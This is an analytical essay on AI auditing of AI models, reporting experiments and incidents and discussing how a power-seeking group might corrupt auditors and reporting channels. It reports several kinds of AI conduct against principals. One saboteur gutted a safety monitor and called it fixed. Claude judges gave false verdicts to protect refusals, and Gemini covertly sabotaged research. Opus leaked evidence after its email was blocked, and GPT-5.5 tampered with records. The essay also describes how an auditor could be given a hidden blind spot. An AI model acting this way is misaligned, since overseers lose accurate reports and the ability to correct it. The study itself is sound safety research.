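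AI and human auditors together can do better than AI auditors alone. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless ones. Asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, one saboteur emptied the monitor's lists of warning signs and reported it fixed. Petri, Anthropic's open-source auditing agent, produced about 2,100 transcripts, but its overall reports and scores exposed only one saboteur. A researcher who didn't know which models were which then read some of the transcripts with the most worrying scores and correctly classified all five models within two hours.

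The automated auditor, Petri, had almost always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual transcripts, but lost the evidence when it summarised thousands of them. The researcher mostly had to read what Petri had already found, which a small team could do for many models. But the test was fairly easy because the sabotaging models hadn't learned to hide what they were doing.

The record outside these games is less encouraging. Anthropic admits that its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment as severe as Claude Mythos 5 showed when it broke into real systems. The company's first search for past breaches relied on AI agents and covered roughly 141,000 transcripts, but it missed a set in which Claude also had internet access. Staff found these in August while gathering material for an outside investigation by METR, and one of them contained the company's fourth breach. A much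 larger search afterwards found nothing else as serious.

### Auditors that excuse what they find

An auditor can notice misconduct and still not report it accurately. The AI analysts that METR and Redwood Research used to study the Hugging Face attack sometimes described malicious conduct too kindly. They also missed some of the transcript tampering, including tampering by the agent that had set up the main message board. Wijk and colleagues attribute these misses mostly to the complexity of the tampering, so they don't show that the analysts sympathised with the attackers.

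Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, provide clearer evidence of bias. They collected 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused on ethical grounds to follow an instruction, such as one to help with mass surveillance. They asked other AI models to judge whether Sonnet had followed the instruction, and told them that the developer would use their answer to train future models not to refuse. The correct answer was always no.

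Under these conditions, Claude models gave the wrong answer in 62% to 86% of cases, compared with 1% to 14% for models from four other developers. When the researchers reversed the consequence, so that a wrong answer would discourage refusals, Claude Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74% to 3%. It could evidently tell what had happened, and had changed its answer to protect behaviour it approved of.

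The comparison between developers is unfair to Claude, because the researchers chose transcripts about things that Claude models care about. Models from other developers might give false answers to protect something else. Nobody can rely on an auditor that decides which facts they should know, even though many people would take Claude's side against mass surveillance. The bias also affected Petri when Lynch and colleagues asked it to end its audits with a verdict. It gave the wrong verdict in all ten attempts when running on Claude Opus 4.6 and in none when running on GPT-5.4.

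In another simulation, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged an AI experiment it objected to in 11 of 20 runs. Only one of the other eleven models hid an intervention, and it did so once. Lynch and colleagues worry that an agent could sabotage research it dislikes while an auditor that shares its objection says nothing.

An auditor may also believe the model it is checking. Anthropic tested new monitors on the Mythos 5 breach. Those that read the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the breach, because the reasoning persuaded them that the targets were simulated. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that AIs often don't point out cheating by an earlier AI on the same project. It suggests that the second AI may be misaligned itself and may also have been convinced by the first one's misleading write-up.

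An auditor model's good behaviour can also make its audits less reliable. *ANCHOR* (2026) describes auditor models that refuse to play a malicious user, or play one badly, which makes the tested model look safer than it is.

### Which remedies a ruling group would have

The easiest remedy is to give the judges clearer instructions, which a ruling group could do just as readily as anyone else. When Lynch and colleagues defined non-compliance more strictly, the Claude judges' error rates fell to between about 7% and 23% at most. Several judges often refused to answer instead, which is much better than a false answer because staff can see the refusal and check the case themselves.

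An AI auditor from another developer is less likely to share a model's biases. Anthropic and OpenAI tried this in 2025 by testing each other's public models (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*). A group that controlled one company could buy access to a rival's model, but it would have to send its secrets to the rival. It could avoid this by running an open-weight model on its own computers. That model would probably be less capable than the one it was auditing, and the group would have to worry about loyalties that the model's makers might have planted.

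OpenAI already uses older models as a second check, and they are easier to obtain because the group would own them. But an older model from the same developer may have similar values. Claude Opus 4.6 still gave the wrong answer 62% of the time in the surveillance and welfare cases, so it would have been a poor check on the newer Claude models. Older models are also easier for a more capable model to fool.

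Human spot checks helped most in the sabotage experiment. The group could run them, but only with the few people it trusted with its secrets, who could read far fewer transcripts.

### When AI models report wrongdoing

In tests, AI models have sometimes reported wrongdoing without permission. Pistillo and colleagues list this as a misaligned behaviour, and Bowman and colleagues tested for it in 2025. In 2026, Lynch and colleagues examined it in a simulated AI company, where an assistant discovers that the company is about to make a false public claim about a new model's safety. The company plans to say that the model resists an attack that puts 150 examples of bad behaviour in the prompt, but an older test shows it failing with 15.

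In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 raised the matter with the person responsible, then the team leader, then the company's leaders, who said they were confident in the result. Opus accepted this at first. After the responsible employee resigned and the old test results disappeared, it tried to email the company's outside auditors, but the system blocked the message. Opus then gave the evidence to a frightened junior researcher, told her which outside routes remained, and helped her word an innocent-sounding question to researchers at other companies. It warned her of the risk to her job and said it wasn't asking her to be a whistleblower, but it kept giving her reasons to act.

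In 260 runs across 13 models, the models sent confidential information outside the company only nine times, or in about 3% of runs. This count excludes reports to managers and coaching like the junior researcher received, which couldn't be counted reliably. The models therefore seem unreliable as a replacement for human whistleblowers, even when the company really is misleading the public.

They were also inconsistent. In a second simulation, the founder of a failing company asked an assistant to help hide from investors a $35,000 payment to himself. GPT-5.5 tampered with the company's records in 13 of 20 runs. In other runs it refused to help, and in at least one it warned the investors from the founder's laptop after he had told it to stop.

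These tests measure how willing models are to report misconduct, but they can't measure how often a report would be wrong, because the wrongdoing in both stories was real. Even a small error rate could make most reports false. For example, an AI assistant might work through a million sessions, 100 of which involve serious misconduct. If it reported 90 of those and one in every thousand innocent sessions, it would make about 1,000 false reports, and only about one report in twelve would be right.

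Developers discourage models from reporting people to outsiders partly because of such mistakes. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, forbids them from acting as "an enforcer of laws or morality" and tells them to refuse to help instead. Anthropic's constitution for Claude likewise favors raising concerns or declining to continue, and warns that a model may reason its way into drastic action one plausible step at a time. An unjustified leak can ruin an innocent person, and nobody can take it back. Pistillo and colleagues would treat a model used in government that sent out classified information as an insider threat, as they would a person who did the same.

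### Reporting to a fixed safety office

A compromise would be to let models report misconduct only to one safety office. As companies hand more work to agents, an AI model may be the only witness to much of it, and it has no career to protect. A permitted route might also prevent some leaks, since Opus 4.5 went to several people inside the company before it went to outsiders. The model could send a short report pointing to the relevant records, and staff could check these before anyone suffered because of a mistaken report.

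But false reports could overwhelm the office, and people might stop trusting their assistants with anything private. To get a rival investigated, somebody could plant forged documents where a model would find them. A misaligned model could accuse the employees who were about to restrict it. Reports about people therefore need much more caution. The case for such an office is strongest for reports about other AI agents, such as one that disables a monitor, because staff can usually check those reports against logs.

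An office that receives models' reports would do little to restrain a company's leaders if it answered to them. They could ignore the reports or train the next model not to make any, and retraining a model would attract less attention than dismissing an employee. An office outside the company would be harder to control, though leaders could still cut the model's connection to it. The office could check for this by occasionally staging a fake incident and seeing whether a report arrived. However, a model that recognised the fake might report it and stay silent about real incidents.

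### An auditor with one blind spot

Suppose a ruling group has given its AI systems a secret loyalty to its leader. The group wants an auditor that exposes any system with a different goal but never mentions this loyalty.

The group could probably build something like this. Without being trained to, Claude Opus 4.8 judged the same transcripts accurately or falsely depending on the consequences. Developers can also deliberately give a model very selective behaviour. One AuditBench model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. The auditing agent rarely noticed this when it could only chat with the model.

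The group would use a selective auditor to mislead other people who read the reports, such as ordinary staff or visiting evaluators. For its own use, it could run an honest auditor in private and ignore the loyalty it expected to find. Removing the awkward findings from an honest auditor's reports would be a simpler way to mislead readers. But the person removing them would know the secret, and an automatic filter would need some description of what to remove, which would be damning if anybody found it.

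Relying on the selective auditor would be dangerous because an AI with its own goal could exploit its blind spot. For example, the auditor might have learned to ignore unexplained transfers to the leader's server because the loyal systems secretly copy documents there. The disloyal AI could then copy itself to that server, and the auditor would not report it. The group could narrow the exemption, but only by building more details of its plan into the auditor.

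The group could test the auditor by planting disloyal goals in 20 other models. But an auditor that missed 10% of such goals would still have about a 12% chance of finding all 20, and the test would cover only the kinds of disloyalty the group had thought of. Training the auditor to deceive some of its readers might also make it less honest with the group, since researchers have found that narrow training in bad behaviour can cause misbehaviour in other areas. An auditor that came to prefer another AI's goal to the leader's might protect that AI, as the Claude judges protected refusals.

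If outsiders tested the group's auditor on loyalties they had planted themselves, it could report all of those and still conceal the real one. They would do better to run their own auditor on the group's models. In AuditBench, one tool had the target model write the user's side of a conversation. The model that favoured Anthropic's researchers invented users who said they worked there, which helped the auditing agent identify the favouritism in 29 of 32 runs. A model loyal to a particular leader might reveal that loyalty in the same way. However, these runs excluded versions of the model that had been penalised for confessing, and a group hiding a coup would probably train its models at least as hard not to confess.

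The group would need the same blind spot in a model that reports misconduct, so that it reported disobedient agents and suspicious employees but never the leader. The existing rules against reporting to outsiders, which developers adopted for good reasons, would already keep the model from reporting the leader externally. The group would still have to teach the model that the leader's orders were always legitimate, or it might report the plot to a safety office whose staff didn't know about it. Every copy of the model would then carry that exemption, and an outside auditor might find it in any of them.
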